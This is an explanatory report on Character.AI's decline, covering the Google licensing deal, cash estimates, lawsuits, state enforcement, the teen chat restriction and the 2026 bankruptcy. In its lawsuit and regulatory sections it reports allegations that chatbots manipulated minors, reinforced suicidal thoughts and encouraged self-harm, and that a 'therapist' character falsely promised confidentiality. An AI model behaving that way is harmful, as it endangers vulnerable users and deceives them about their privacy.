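In August 2024, Google paid a reported $2.7 billion in a deal that hired away Character.AI's founders and bought out its investors. The company probably had $300–450 million afterwards, and it lived on that money until it filed for bankruptcy. It began looking for new investment in the summer of 2025, when it probably still had at least $150 million, but found none.

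### What Google paid for

Others took an interest in Character.AI before Google did. In September 2023 the company was reportedly discussing a funding round at a valuation of more than $5 billion, but the round never happened, according to Contrary Research. Elon Musk's xAI had shown interest in buying the company by July 2024. So had Meta, according to the technology news site EM360Tech, which summarised a Financial Times interview with Dominic Perella, the general counsel who took over as chief executive.

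Google and Character.AI considered an outright acquisition but concluded that regulators would probably not allow it, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted by OODA Loop (2024). They instead chose a license-and-hire deal, in which Google licensed the startup's technology and hired its key people without buying the company. Microsoft had made a similar deal with the chatbot company Inflection in March 2024, and Amazon with Adept in June. Regulators were already examining both of those deals, according to a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *Google signs licencing deal with Character.AI* (2024).

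Competition law therefore affected the company's future before anyone could open an inquiry into the deal. If Google had bought Character.AI outright, it would have taken on the running costs. Because Google took a license instead, Character.AI remained independent and still had to pay those costs itself.

Google and Character.AI announced the deal on August 2, 2024. Google received a non-exclusive license to Character.AI's language models, according to CRN's *Google Gets Character.AI Co-founders In New Deal*. The license covered only the models that existed that summer, according to Eulerpool, a financial data site. Character.AI kept the technology and could license it to others.

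### Who got the money

Most of the money went to shareholders. According to a report in The Information, excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Hires Character.AI Cofounders and Licenses Its Models*, Character.AI's leaders told staff that investors would receive about $88 a share, roughly 2.5 times the price in the March 2023 funding round. That price valued the company at $2.5 billion. The investors who put $150 million into that round would have received about $375 million after 17 months.

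Employees received cash at the same price for their vested shares, which they had already earned by staying long enough. They would receive more as their remaining shares vested, according to Techyes, which reproduces a report from The Verge. The payments gave them a reason to stay, but only until those shares had all vested.

Published figures for the total differ. The Wall Street Journal put the license fee at $2 billion, while later reports generally gave $2.7 billion. The lower figure may cover only part of the package.

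Homebrew, a venture capital firm that had invested in Character.AI, welcomed the deal in *Congrats to Character.ai on its Agreement With Google* (2024). It thanked Shazeer for the chance to share in what he had created, and was also pleased because its partners, former Google employees, still owned Google shares.

### Who left, and who owned the company afterwards

About 30 members of the research team followed Shazeer and De Freitas to Google. *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders* puts the workforce before the deal at roughly 130, while Contrary Research's profile puts it at 185, so the company lost between a sixth and a quarter of its people. It soon let ten more go, including recruiters who specialised in hiring AI engineers. According to Eulerpool, Perella said the business no longer needed those jobs.

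The people who left had worked on the company's most valuable technology. By June 2024, Character.AI had cut the cost of serving its models 33-fold, according to Contrary Research, and it spent far less per conversation than a competitor would have paid to use another developer's model. It did this under Shazeer, who had spent much of his career making such models more efficient.

The company used Google's money to buy out its investors and gave ownership to its employees. Perella told the Financial Times that this was perhaps "unheard of in Silicon Valley". EM360Tech reports that his own stake was less than 10%.

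Employee ownership was a serious drawback for a company losing money. Venture capital firms often put more into a struggling startup to protect what they have already invested, but Character.AI's investors had taken their profit and had nothing left to protect. The employees who now owned the company could not cover losses of many millions of dollars a month. A new investor would have had one advantage, because no earlier investors would have had first claim on the proceeds of a sale.

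### How long could the cash last?

No published account of the deal gives the amount the company kept, but it can be roughly estimated from Perella's statement in the autumn of 2024 that the company could operate for the next 18 months. Durán reports the statement in *Character.ai quits AI model race after $4b Google deal* (the $4 billion is in Australian dollars).

Compute cost $13.8 million a month in 2024. If other costs were the same as in August 2026, the company was losing $19–20 million a month when Perella spoke, and at that rate it would have lost $340–360 million over 18 months. He may have been counting on a lower compute bill, since the company had decided to stop training its own models from scratch. With compute at its 2025 average of $10 million a month, the company would have lost about $270 million over the same period.

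At the mid-2025 loss of about $15 million a month, $270–360 million would have lasted 18 to 24 months from the deal, until between February and August 2026. When the company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, it still had $59.4 million, or about $52 million without Disney's advance payment.

Character.AI lasted longer than this estimate partly because its losses kept falling. It may also have started with more cash. The table shows the company's total known spending between the deal and the filing, assuming that salaries were at their 2026 level throughout and that revenue rose steadily between the months with published figures.

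| | August–December 2024 | 2025 | January–September 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | $69 million | $120 million | $62 million | $251 million |
| Salaries and benefits | $12 million | $30 million | $22 million | $64 million |
| Revenue | $6 million | $27 million | $39 million | $72 million |
| Costs minus revenue | $75 million | $123 million | $45 million | $243 million |

Adding the $52 million that remained gives a starting sum of about $295 million. This excludes legal bills, marketing and the company's other costs. If those costs were at their August 2026 level of $4–6 million a month for all 26 months, the company would have needed $400–450 million at the start. Some were probably lower in 2024, and some may not have been cash expenses.

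A starting sum of $300–450 million equals 11–17% of the $2.7 billion, and Character.AI may have had part of it before Google paid anything.

### The search for money in 2025 and 2026

Perella had planned to sign more licensing deals and return to venture capital investors. In August 2025, a year after the founders left, The Information reported that the company, by then run by Karandeep Anand, had discussed a sale with potential buyers and bankers. Its executives had also sounded out investors about raising a few hundred million dollars at a valuation above $1 billion.

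The company probably still had $150–230 million that August, enough for at least ten months, so it did not yet urgently need money. This estimate is worked back from its cash at the bankruptcy filing.

The money Character.AI wanted would probably have been enough to save it. The company lost roughly $145 million over the following year. By the earlier estimates, it would have lost another $65–190 million from August 2026 before breaking even, for a total of $210–335 million. An extra $200 million, added to the cash it already had, would have covered these losses unless a court had awarded very large damages.

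But a $1 billion valuation was high for a company that was losing about $6 for every dollar it earned. The valuation was 33 times Character.AI's annual revenue, which PYMNTS describes as roughly in line with other AI apps, but an investor would have had to believe that its losses would shrink relative to revenue.

A buyer would have received the app and the website, according to PYMNTS. The models were worth less to a buyer than they had been to Google, which already had a license to the 2024 versions. For newer models, the company relied on DeepSeek, Meta and other developers, and a buyer could get those models without buying Character.AI. The main attraction was therefore the audience, much of which was young. Parents had already filed two lawsuits, and Texas was investigating.

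The company hired an investment bank that same month. According to Rijo, only one of 28 potential buyers made an offer, and the company could not use it.

### Why investors said no

Lawsuits and regulators scared investors away, according to Rijo's summary of the Adams declaration. The company's banker, Adam Dunayer, gave the court a similar explanation for the lack of buyers.

This explanation makes sense for both buyers and investors. Anyone who bought the company outside bankruptcy would usually have inherited the lawsuits. Investors would not have been liable for damages, but the company might have spent their money on settlements instead of the product.

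Blaming the lawsuits was also convenient for Adams and Dunayer, who were asking the court to approve a sale in which the buyer could leave the lawsuits behind. Such a sale would make the assets look attractive if lawsuits were the only obstacle, but it would not solve the problem if investors had turned the company down because it lost too much on each user. Investors who disliked the losses may also have found it easier to mention the lawsuits.

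Character.AI's finances alone would have put off many investors in August 2025, when compute still cost several times what it earned. Its figures were much better by August 2026, but by then it had spent most of its cash and faced more legal trouble, including a lawsuit from Pennsylvania.

Koebler argues that the costs in the court papers are typical of AI companies. As Bot Mutiny summarises his argument, OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly raised new money, while Google and Meta can pay for AI with advertising income. Character.AI had neither source, so it could not survive losses that a larger company could have carried for years.

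### When employees lost confidence

Doubts about the company's viability began within days of the Google deal. Press accounts of the Adams declaration report resignations by employees who had such doubts, but do not give the dates.

Perella faced about 100 employees at a staff retreat in Napa, California, that August. They knew him only as the company's lawyer, and he expected them to yell at him. They questioned him closely about the company's future, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Founders Jump Ship for Big Tech, Leaving Colleagues Stranded* (2025).

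Daily users rose from 3.5 million in October 2023 to 6 million in July 2024, according to Contrary Research, but by late summer the company's leaders were worried about a sharp slowdown in user growth. Perella told staff in September that the return to school was partly responsible, according to messages seen by The Information.

Both events came before Megan Garcia sued in October 2024, so the lawsuits cannot have started the employees' doubts, though they surely added to them.

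By August 2025 the company had roughly 70 employees, according to PYMNTS, about half the number who had stayed after the Google deal a year earlier. It had 86 at the end of September 2026, so if the two counts are comparable, it must have hired some replacements. Employees who stayed owned shares that would pay off only if someone bought the company or invested in it. As the search for a buyer or investor went on, the shares became a weaker reason to stay.

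### Did Google ruin the company or keep it alive?

*A Couple Elephants in the Character.AI Bankruptcy Room* (Siegler, 2026) argues that Google "gutted" Character.AI by taking Shazeer and several of his top people, and that this is partly why its technology is now worth so little. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) calls Google's $2.7 billion a "lifeline".

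The company needed money in 2024. It had raised about $150 million in total, according to The Verge, and spent about $97 million on compute alone in the seven months before the deal. Subscriptions brought in very little. Without Google or another backer, it would probably have run out of cash within months.

Another backer might have come forward while Shazeer was still in charge. Siegler says Shazeer was the main reason for the price Google paid, and xAI and Meta had also been interested. But investors had already failed to agree on a $5 billion valuation when the founders were there and no family had sued. Shazeer could probably have raised money at a lower valuation, though he would then have had to keep paying for models that Perella said were too expensive for even a large startup to train.

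After the founders left, the company's revenue rose and its compute bill fell. In September 2023, under Shazeer, the company had said it had no plans to sell advertising, but advertising later brought in almost half its revenue. Perella said the staff were split between those who wanted to train the best possible models and those who wanted to build a consumer product. The deal settled that dispute in favour of the product.

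Siegler's argument is stronger on the company's appeal to investors. Futurism reported in 2025 that investors had once valued it as a "closed-loop" developer. Such a company owns both the model and the app, so it can use people's conversations to improve the model, which should attract more people. The switch to open-weight models weakened that appeal because competitors could use the same models. Jamie MacEwan, an analyst at Enders Analysis, warned in 2024 that the company would struggle to keep a technological lead without its founders, according to Eulerpool.

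A startup can still find a buyer after losing its leaders to Google. In July 2025, Google hired the top executives of Windsurf, a company that made coding tools, under a $2.4 billion licensing deal. By the following month, Cognition, another AI coding company, had bought the rest of Windsurf for an undisclosed price, according to PYMNTS. Windsurf did not, however, have Character.AI's legal problems involving children.

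Garcia sued Character.AI less than three months after the Google deal. The company was probably easier to sell in those months than at any later time, but it had just received enough cash to last 18 months, and Perella planned to keep it independent.

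## What did the lawsuits and regulators cost?

In August 2026 Character Technologies spent $4–6 million on everything other than compute and salaries, including its outside legal bills. Without any of that spending, the company would still have lost $3–4 million that month, so the lawsuits did not create the loss. But they may have determined whether the company could survive it, because they used up cash and left a potential liability that no investor could measure.

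### The cases

The main cases before the bankruptcy were:

| Filed | Claimant | Court | Main claims | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Megan Garcia | Federal court, Middle District of Florida | Wrongful death, defective product, negligence, deceptive practices | Settlement agreed January 2026, case dismissed October 2026 |
| December 9, 2024 | A.F. and another parent | Federal court, Eastern District of Texas | Defective product, negligence, deceptive practices | Settlement agreed January 2026 |
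| September 15, 2025 | The Montoya family and two others | Federal courts in Colorado (two cases) and New York (one) | Defective product, negligence, wrongful death (Montoya) | Settlement agreed January 2026 |
| January 8, 2026 | Kentucky's attorney general | Franklin Circuit Court, Kentucky | Unfair and deceptive practices, misuse of children's data | Pending at the bankruptcy filing |
| May 1, 2026 | Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine | Commonwealth Court of Pennsylvania | Characters posing as licensed medical professionals | Pending at the bankruptcy filing |

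Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google. She alleged that a manipulative chatbot drew her son into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts, as Jones (2026) recounts in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*. Her lawyers argued that the app was a defective product. The company asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protected what its chatbots wrote.

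Judge Anne Conway refused most of that request in May 2025. At this stage of a case, a judge assumes the allegations are true and asks only whether they would amount to a legal claim. Conway was not prepared to hold at that point that a chatbot's output is speech. She let the product claims proceed where they concerned the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, but not where they concerned the ideas its characters expressed. She dismissed a claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, and she kept Google in the case.

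The ruling made the case much more expensive, although it did not find the company at fault. Garcia's lawyers could now demand internal documents and question employees under oath as the case moved toward trial. Other families whose children had used the app could make the same argument.

In the Texas case, one parent alleged that chatbots had encouraged a 17-year-old boy to harm himself and turned him against his family. Another alleged that the service had exposed a girl to sexual content from the age of nine. The complaint runs to 243 pages, including exhibits, according to *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026). Three more families sued on the same day in September 2025, blaming the company and Google for harm that included a suicide and a suicide attempt, according to Law360's *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*.

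The month before those three suits, Character Technologies had hired bankers to find a buyer or new funding. Four days before the suits, the Federal Trade Commission ordered the company and six others to explain how they protected children. Answering such an order takes up lawyers' and employees' time. The order does not accuse anyone of breaking the law, but the commission can use what it learns in a later case.

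In January 2026 the company, its founders and Google agreed to settle five cases in Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York, apparently the five family cases in the table. They did not publish the terms. Kentucky sued the same month. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls this the first state action against an AI chatbot.

Kentucky sued the company and its founders, but not Google. It alleged that the service exposed children to sexual content, violence and encouragement of self-harm, and that the company misled parents about these risks. The state also accused the company of using people's chats to improve its model after collecting them for another purpose, according to *Kentucky Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Character.AI*, by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz. According to State AG Report's *Kentucky AG Moves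 to Shut Down Unsafe AI Chats*, Kentucky asked for changes to the product, civil penalties, its legal costs and disgorgement (handing over the profits of unlawful conduct).

Pennsylvania's case was narrower. The State Board of Medicine's petition ran to 14 pages, compared with Kentucky's 52. A medical licensing board only has to show that the company broke the rules on who may practise medicine, not that a chatbot injured anyone.

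Other states were investigating but had not sued. Texas opened an inquiry into Character.AI and 14 other companies under two state laws on children's safety and data privacy (Texas Attorney General, *Attorney General Ken Paxton Launches Investigations into Character.AI*). Illinois and several other states began investigating after Garcia's suit and found potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

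### Legal fees and settlements

Press accounts of the Adams declaration mention high legal costs. They give no total for lawyers' fees, settlements or insurance, but they do set some limits on the amount. Bot Mutiny noted that the company had not yet filed its schedules, the detailed lists of what it owned and owed, when it made its first requests to the court.

If compute made up 45% of costs from January to August 2026, the company spent about $49 million in those months on everything except compute and salaries. Lawyers' fees and settlement costs in the operating accounts must have been below that amount, because it also covered marketing, outside suppliers and other expenses. If the 45% was for August alone, the limit for that month was $4.8–5.4 million.

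The 2026 figures may not include all the settlement costs. Accounting rules generally require a company to record a loss once it is probable and the company can estimate it, and that point could have come before the January agreement. Harrison Dupré dates Garcia's settlement to 2025.

Insurers also reimbursed the company for some settlements, and Google may have paid a share as a co-defendant. Google's claim of just over $4 million came first on the list of largest creditors. The company therefore cannot have owed any family more than that in unpaid settlement money when it filed for bankruptcy, unless it treated the amount as undetermined.

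Character.AI also had to pay its lawyers. The order dismissing Garcia's case was the 278th entry on the court's docket, after two years of litigation without a trial. A dozen lawyers each working 100 hours a month at $1,000 an hour would cost $1.2 million a month. A bill of about that size seems plausible for the busiest months, since the company faced five family cases, two state actions, a federal inquiry and several state investigations. The bill may have been lower by August 2026, because the family cases had been heading for settlement since January.

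### Safety and compliance work

Six of the company's 18 remaining employees worked on safety in October 2026. Salaries and benefits averaged roughly $29,000 a month per employee that year, so the six would have cost about $175,000 a month. The team was probably bigger before Disney hired most of the workforce.

Outside suppliers added to the cost. Age assurance, which means estimating or verifying a user's age, often involves a specialist firm that charges for each check. In 2026 the company also announced closer monitoring of conversations, more help for users who mentioned suicide or self-harm, and a way to block other users, according to *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026). If a second model scans messages for signs of danger, its cost is part of the compute bill and would not appear in the accounts as a safety expense.

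Character.AI built some of its safety systems only after the lawsuits began, so it was paying for them and for lawyers at the same time. According to the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), Kentucky's secretary of state revoked the company's authority to do business there in October 2024 because it had not filed an annual report. The missed filing suggests that a company with millions of users had very little administration, though it does not show that the app was unsafe.

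The largest cost of compliance may have been the revenue lost from teenagers after the company closed open-ended chat to them. The company probably spent much less on safety work than on compute, but safety spending, unlike legal fees, could not fall to zero after a settlement.

### Claims that nobody could price

The company's remaining legal cost was its contingent liability for undecided and future claims, which used no cash but could keep the company from getting more.

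Settling with five sets of claimants did not remove the risk of more lawsuits, because a settlement binds only the people who sign it. The attorneys general counted 2.1 million US accounts whose holders had given an age under 18, according to Rijo, and other children may have given a false age. Very few of these children would ever sue. But in most states the time limit for a child's injury claim does not start until the child turns 18, so someone who was 13 in 2025 might still be able to sue in the early 2030s.

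State penalties were just as hard to predict. Kentucky's consumer protection law allows up to $2,000 for each wilful violation. Kentucky has about 1.3% of the US population, so if the declared under-18 accounts were spread evenly, about 27,000 would be there. If a court treated each account as a wilful violation and imposed the maximum, the penalty would be about $55 million, almost all of the company's cash when it filed. A court would be unlikely to go that far, but Kentucky is one small state, and 39 states and the District of Columbia signed the October notice.

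Nobody had a good basis for estimating the odds or the cost of losses from new suits against Character.AI. No jury had ever put a value on a death or injury in a case against the company. An investor can often deal with a known risk by paying less. If new suits had a one-in-ten chance of costing $200 million, for example, the expected cost would be $20 million, and the investor could ask for a price $20 million lower, but a one-in-three chance would have been about as easy to defend.

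This supports what the company's banker said about the "litigation and regulatory overhang", but it does not show how many of the 28 potential buyers would have made an offer without that overhang. Buyers also had to consider the company's operating losses, which were much easier to calculate.

### What bankruptcy did to the claims

The automatic stay halted private suits against the company on October 12. A family with an unsettled case must now file a claim for payment from whatever money is left. The bankruptcy judge, Brendan Shannon, can't hold the trial, because federal law requires a district court to try injury and wrongful death claims. Many such claims settle instead. A family can also ask the judge to lift the stay so it can seek money from the company's insurers.

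The stay ordinarily protects only the bankrupt company. Google and the founders did not file for bankruptcy, so families can still sue them, and Google has far more money than Character Technologies ever had. Kentucky can also continue its case against the founders.

The automatic stay restricts governments less than it restricts families. *The Interests of State Governments in Commercial Bankruptcy Cases* (2022), conference material from the American Bankruptcy Institute, quotes the exception in section 362(b)(4) of the Bankruptcy Code. A government may start or continue a case to enforce its "police and regulatory power", and may enforce any resulting judgment "other than a money judgment". The institute gives the example of a company whose pollution is still spreading when it files for bankruptcy. Without the exception, a polluter could keep polluting by going bankrupt.

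State lawyers have long worried about bankruptcy becoming a "haven for wrongdoers", a phrase repeated in *Collection, Enforcement and Bankruptcy* (2021), a handbook chapter from the National Association of Attorneys General. Under the exception, the Kentucky court could still set the size of a penalty and order Character Technologies to improve its age checks. But Kentucky would have to wait with the other creditors to collect the penalty.

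A state seeking a penalty might collect nothing. In a Chapter 7 liquidation, a trustee sells what is left and shares out the proceeds, and fines that do not compensate anyone for a loss rank behind ordinary unsecured claims. A grieving family or an unpaid software supplier would therefore be paid before the state.

Orders to change the product have a different weakness, because the company intended to sell it. The company sought a sale free of earlier claims "to the fullest extent authorized" by section 363, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*. A buyer would have to obey consumer protection law itself, but it might not be liable for the old company's conduct. The states responded by asking the court to put conditions on the sale.

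### Would the company have survived without the lawsuits?

Koebler reports that the company partly blamed enormous legal costs in its filings, but that the filings also show a business that was "wildly unsustainable" even without those costs. Law360 summarises the company's explanation as high development costs, but in a public statement quoted by CBS News, the chief executive mentioned legal and regulatory problems first.

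The accounts for August 2026 support Koebler. Compute and salaries alone cost more than the company earned that month, so it would still have lost money if the lawsuits had ended.

The longer-term outlook is less clear. The company's loss was shrinking, and it had an estimated balance of just under $70 million in mid-August, not counting Disney's advance payment. The estimate adds two months of losses to the cash the company held at the filing. The table below shows how much the company would have lost before breaking even if its legal costs had stopped in August. It starts from a loss of $8.5 million, the middle of the company's range, and assumes that monthly revenue kept growing by a little over $0.2 million a month.

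| Legal costs in August | Loss without them | Further losses if compute costs fall 3.5% a month | Further losses if compute costs stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $8.5 million | $95 million | $170 million |
| $1 million | $7.5 million | $70 million | $130 million |
| $2.5 million | $6.0 million | $45 million | $85 million |
| $5 million | $3.5 million | $15 million | $30 million |

If compute costs had kept falling, saving a little over $1 million a month in legal costs would have made the company's cash last until break-even. That is about the cost of the dozen lawyers in the earlier example. If compute costs had stopped falling, the company would have needed to save about $3 million a month in legal costs, which seems high for a month when the family cases were already close to an end.

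Without the lawsuits, Character.AI would also have kept the money it spent on lawyers before August 2026, about $22 million if it spent $1 million a month from October 2024. The company would have been easier to sell, and its employees would have had one less reason to leave.

"Wildly unsustainable" fairly describes any month in the accounts, but it is too strong as a prediction that the company would have failed whatever happened in court. The more hopeful scenarios depend on a year or two of steady improvement, and the company had already made the easiest savings. The lawsuits probably reduced its chance of survival from poor to almost none.

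### A cost of the product, or an outside misfortune?

The families and the states regard the lawsuits as a consequence of how the company ran its business, whereas this comparison treats them as separate from it. They say Character Technologies saved money by releasing a chatbot without adequate age checks or filters, which harmed children and led their parents to sue. On that view, avoiding the lawsuits would have required stronger safeguards from the start. The company would have spent more on safety in 2022 and 2023, and might have had fewer young users to show investors.

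Kentucky argues that Character.AI's founders knew the danger. It cites Google's decision, before the company existed, not to release the founders' earlier model, LaMDA, because of safety concerns. The Kentucky Attorney General also quotes a 2023 interview in which Shazeer said that large companies worried about products "that can say anything", and that he planned to "launch as fast as we can". The interview is good evidence that the founders were in a hurry, but weaker evidence that they expected children to come to harm, since an embarrassing answer from a chatbot was also a risk for Google.

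The attorneys general made a similar accusation in the bankruptcy court, writing that the company had marketed its service as harmless entertainment "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). In their notice, they cited a test by the US PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America, both consumer groups. As Jones describes the test, a chatbot posing as a therapist promised a tester that anything they shared would stay "just between you and me". The company states in its documentation that it trains its models on users' interactions.

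That test shows that at least one character made a false promise about privacy, but it can't show that a chatbot caused a death. This was the hardest thing for the families to prove, because a teenager who talks to a chatbot for hours may already be in distress. The five cases settled before a jury could weigh the evidence, and no court had found the company responsible for a death by the time it went bankrupt.

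The company defended itself partly by saying that its characters were fiction, and it put a notice in chats telling users to treat them that way. It also pointed to changes it had made. When it closed open-ended chat to under-18s, it called this one of several "extraordinary steps" that were in many respects "more conservative than our peers" (quoted in Giella). Kentucky replied in its complaint that a child could still get in by entering a false date of birth.

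In December 2026, US states and foreign regulators were still investigating the company and private suits remained unresolved, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The states objected that the company had adopted its safety measures voluntarily, so a new owner could drop them.

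## What did closing open-ended chat to teenagers do to the business?

In November 2025 Character.AI began barring people under 18 from open-ended chat, its main feature. If the company's own count of teenagers was about right, the change raised or lowered its monthly loss by less than $1 million, compared with a total monthly loss of $8–9 million in August 2026. The service lost many users over the following year, but those who had said they were teenagers were too few to account for most of the decline.

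### What the company closed, and when

On October 29, 2025, the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by November 25. Until then, it would limit them to two hours a day at first and less as the deadline approached, according to Fortune (2025). TIME reported from an interview with Karandeep Anand, then chief executive, that users spent an average of 70 to 80 minutes a day on the service at the time, so the two-hour limit affected only the heavier users.

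After the deadline, teenagers could still read their old conversations but could no longer create characters or talk to them, according to *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*. They also kept access to a feed of short AI-generated videos, which they could personalise with their own characters.

The main replacement was Stories, a form of interactive fiction that the company launched on November 25 (Silberling, 2025, *Character.AI will offer interactive ‘Stories’ to kids instead of open-ended chat*). Users make choices within a guided plot, whereas in open-ended chat they can type anything and the conversation has no set end. Stories suited a change of direction that Anand was already promoting. In themediabrain's *Interview with Character.AI CEO Karan Anand*, he described the service as what would result "if Roblox, TikTok, and Wattpad had a baby".

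The date when the last teenagers lost access is less clear. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, gives November 25. But the Adams declaration, as Rijo reports it, describes several months of restrictions starting in October 2025 before the company eliminated teenagers' access. Some teenagers may have kept chatting into 2026, which makes the effect of the closure harder to see in that winter's revenue.

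### How the service decided who was a minor

Character.AI had relied on the date of birth that users entered. It now added an age assurance model, built in-house, which estimated a person's age from the kinds of characters they chose to talk to and from other data from the site and third parties. The model applied to new and existing accounts, and the service moved anyone the model flagged as under 18 to the version for teenagers, according to *Character ai under 18 chat ban*.

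Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s* reports that the company combined this model with tools from outside firms such as Persona, which verifies identities. Anand told TechCrunch, in an interview reprinted in BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids*, that the company planned to use face scans and identity documents if those tools could not determine a user's age.

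If an age-detection system misses a teenager, the company keeps the user but also the legal risk. The company may also lose customers it was entitled to serve when the system mistakes adults for teenagers.

A liking for cartoon heroes or school stories is a rough guide to someone's age, and even a fairly accurate model would wrongly flag many adults because they were the large majority of users. Suppose the service had 2 million minors among 20 million users, and the model caught 90% of the minors and wrongly flagged 5% of the adults. It would flag 1.8 million minors and 900,000 adults, so a third of those flagged would be adults.

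Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about the age checks the day after the announcement, although child safety advocates had praised the decision. The Kentucky Attorney General's objection that users can easily enter a fake age also appears in a guide for schools and families on Hwb, the Welsh government's education site. A model that looks at behaviour should catch some of these children, but neither document measures how many.

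### Why the company did it

In its announcement, Character.AI said it did not take the step lightly but thought it was "the right thing to do" given questions about how teenagers should use the technology (The American Bazaar). It also mentioned questions from regulators (MLex, 2025) and promised to fund an independent non-profit, the AI Safety Lab.

Anand gave TIME a partly different explanation, saying the timing had nothing to do with the lawsuits. He pointed to research by OpenAI and Anthropic on sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with people. He said the long-term effects of talking to chatbots could be unhealthy or were not fully understood.

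These concerns may have been sincere, but the legal situation very likely played a part too. The new family lawsuits and the Federal Trade Commission's order had come only weeks before. Senator Josh Hawley had also proposed a national ban on AI companion apps for minors.

By closing open-ended chat to teenagers when competitors had not, Character.AI risked losing those users to them. Anand told TIME it would be sad if users moved to platforms that were "not taking this responsibility". He welcomed Hawley's bill, whose national ban would have removed that risk.

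States kept pressing the company after the restriction. Kentucky sued ten weeks after the announcement, objecting in part that minors could still use Stories, which the state said included romantic and violent plots. Several other states discussed safety terms with the company for months but "could not reach agreement" before the bankruptcy, according to the notice quoted by Bot Mutiny. Anand expected the company to bring chat back for teenagers once the technology was safer.

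### How many teenagers used the service?

Anand said in October 2025 that fewer than 10% of the service's roughly 20 million monthly users reported being under 18. That is at most about 2 million people worldwide.

The attorneys general cite 2.1 million accounts with a declared age under 18, or 9.7% of the 21.6 million US accounts created by March 13, 2025. That share is close to Anand's, but it measures something different because it covers only the United States and includes abandoned accounts. Both figures also rely on users to enter their real age.

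Children under 13 had to enter a false birth date to use the service at all. Older teenagers could claim to be adults to avoid the restricted version, which became more tempting as the company tightened the restrictions. Anand told TechCrunch that the service had already lost much of its under-18 audience because of earlier safety changes. Some of those teenagers probably left, but others may have opened new accounts with an earlier birth year. The company's count of under-18 users would fall in either case.

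The states argue that the service lacked adequate age checks from 2022 through 2025, so it probably recorded many minors as adults. They don't estimate how many. A few errors overstate the number of minors instead, since one teenager could hold several accounts and a user who truthfully gave an age of 17 in 2023 was an adult by 2025. These errors are probably smaller, because minors could easily enter a false birth date and had a reason to.

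The company described Generations Z and Alpha as the core of its daily users, but the oldest members of Generation Z were in their late twenties, so this description doesn't show how many users were minors.

### Which user numbers can be compared?

Published user numbers for Character.AI range from 3.5 million to 163 million, mostly because they count different things.

| Date | Number | What it counts | Origin |
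|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 30 million | Monthly users | Contrary Research |
| October 2023 | 3.5 million | Daily users | Contrary Research |
| 2024 | 28 million | Monthly users, supposedly a peak | Unclear |
| July 2024 | 6 million | Daily users | Contrary Research |
| February 2025 | 20 million | Monthly users | PYMNTS |
| March 2025 | 21.6 million | US accounts ever created | Company records, cited by Kentucky |
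| October 2025 | 20 million | Monthly users | Anand |
| November 2025 | Over 6 million | Daily users | The company, in TIME |
| October 2026 | 12 million | Monthly users | Adams declaration |
| October 2026 | 163 million | Current and past users | Company motion |

The 28 million figure is the least reliable. Its source is unclear, and it cannot have been the peak if the service already had 30 million monthly users in October 2023.

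Rijo reports that the 163 million figure comes from a footnote explaining why it would cost too much to notify every user of the bankruptcy, even by email. It is a useful measure of how many people had tried the service. If the 163 million and 12 million figures are both right, only about 7% of those people were still active.

Some of the user counts repeat old numbers. Kentucky took its figure of 20 million monthly users from a statistics website's page dated September 2025. The attorneys general were still citing more than 20 million in October 2026, a day after Adams gave a figure of 12 million under oath. Tom Jones reports about 184 million website visits a month in *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore*, but that counts the same person again at each visit and leaves out the mobile app.

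The service appears to have lost about 40% of its monthly users in the year that began with the restriction. The best comparison is between Anand's 20 million and Adams's 12 million, which are worldwide monthly counts given a year apart, each by the company's chief executive. Neither count comes with a definition of "active", and Anand may have been repeating a round number from earlier in the year.

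Character.AI had stopped growing before it closed open-ended chat to teenagers. The number of monthly users was the same in February and October 2025, and the number of daily users had barely changed since July 2024.

### Could teenagers account for the missing users?

The service lost about 8 million monthly users. Even if every declared minor had left, they would have accounted for only a quarter of that loss. Some surely stayed, and a teenager who switched to Stories would still count as an active user.

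The restriction could explain the whole fall through lost teenagers only if 40% of users in October 2025 were minors. That would require at least three undeclared minors for every declared one, and the age checks would have had to drive all of them away. Undeclared minors were probably common, but it seems unlikely that there were that many and that they all left, particularly if a false birth date was still enough to get in.

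Most of the people who left were therefore probably adults. Some of them may have left because of age checks, and 404 Media listed "invasive age verification" among users' complaints in May 2026. But the same users were angry about several other changes, so it isn't clear from the complaints which change made them leave.

The rise in average time spent on the service suggests that many of those who left were light users. The average was 70 to 80 minutes a day in November 2025, and the Adams declaration puts it at about 120 minutes in 2026. In late 2025, about 30% of monthly users were active on a given day. If that share held, 3.6 million people a day used the service in 2026 for a total of 7.2 million hours, compared with 6 million people and about 7.5 million hours in November 2025. Total use would hardly have changed, even though the number of users fell by two-fifths.

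This estimate depends on the two averages measuring the same thing, and the declaration's average may be from before the restriction. If the estimate is right, losing users barely reduced the company's compute use. The estimate also narrows the earlier range for the cost of an hour of chat to about three cents.

### What happened to revenue?

Character.AI had higher revenue and smaller losses after it closed open-ended chat to teenagers than before. Monthly revenue more than doubled between July 2025 and August 2026, so lost income from teenagers cannot by itself explain why the business failed.

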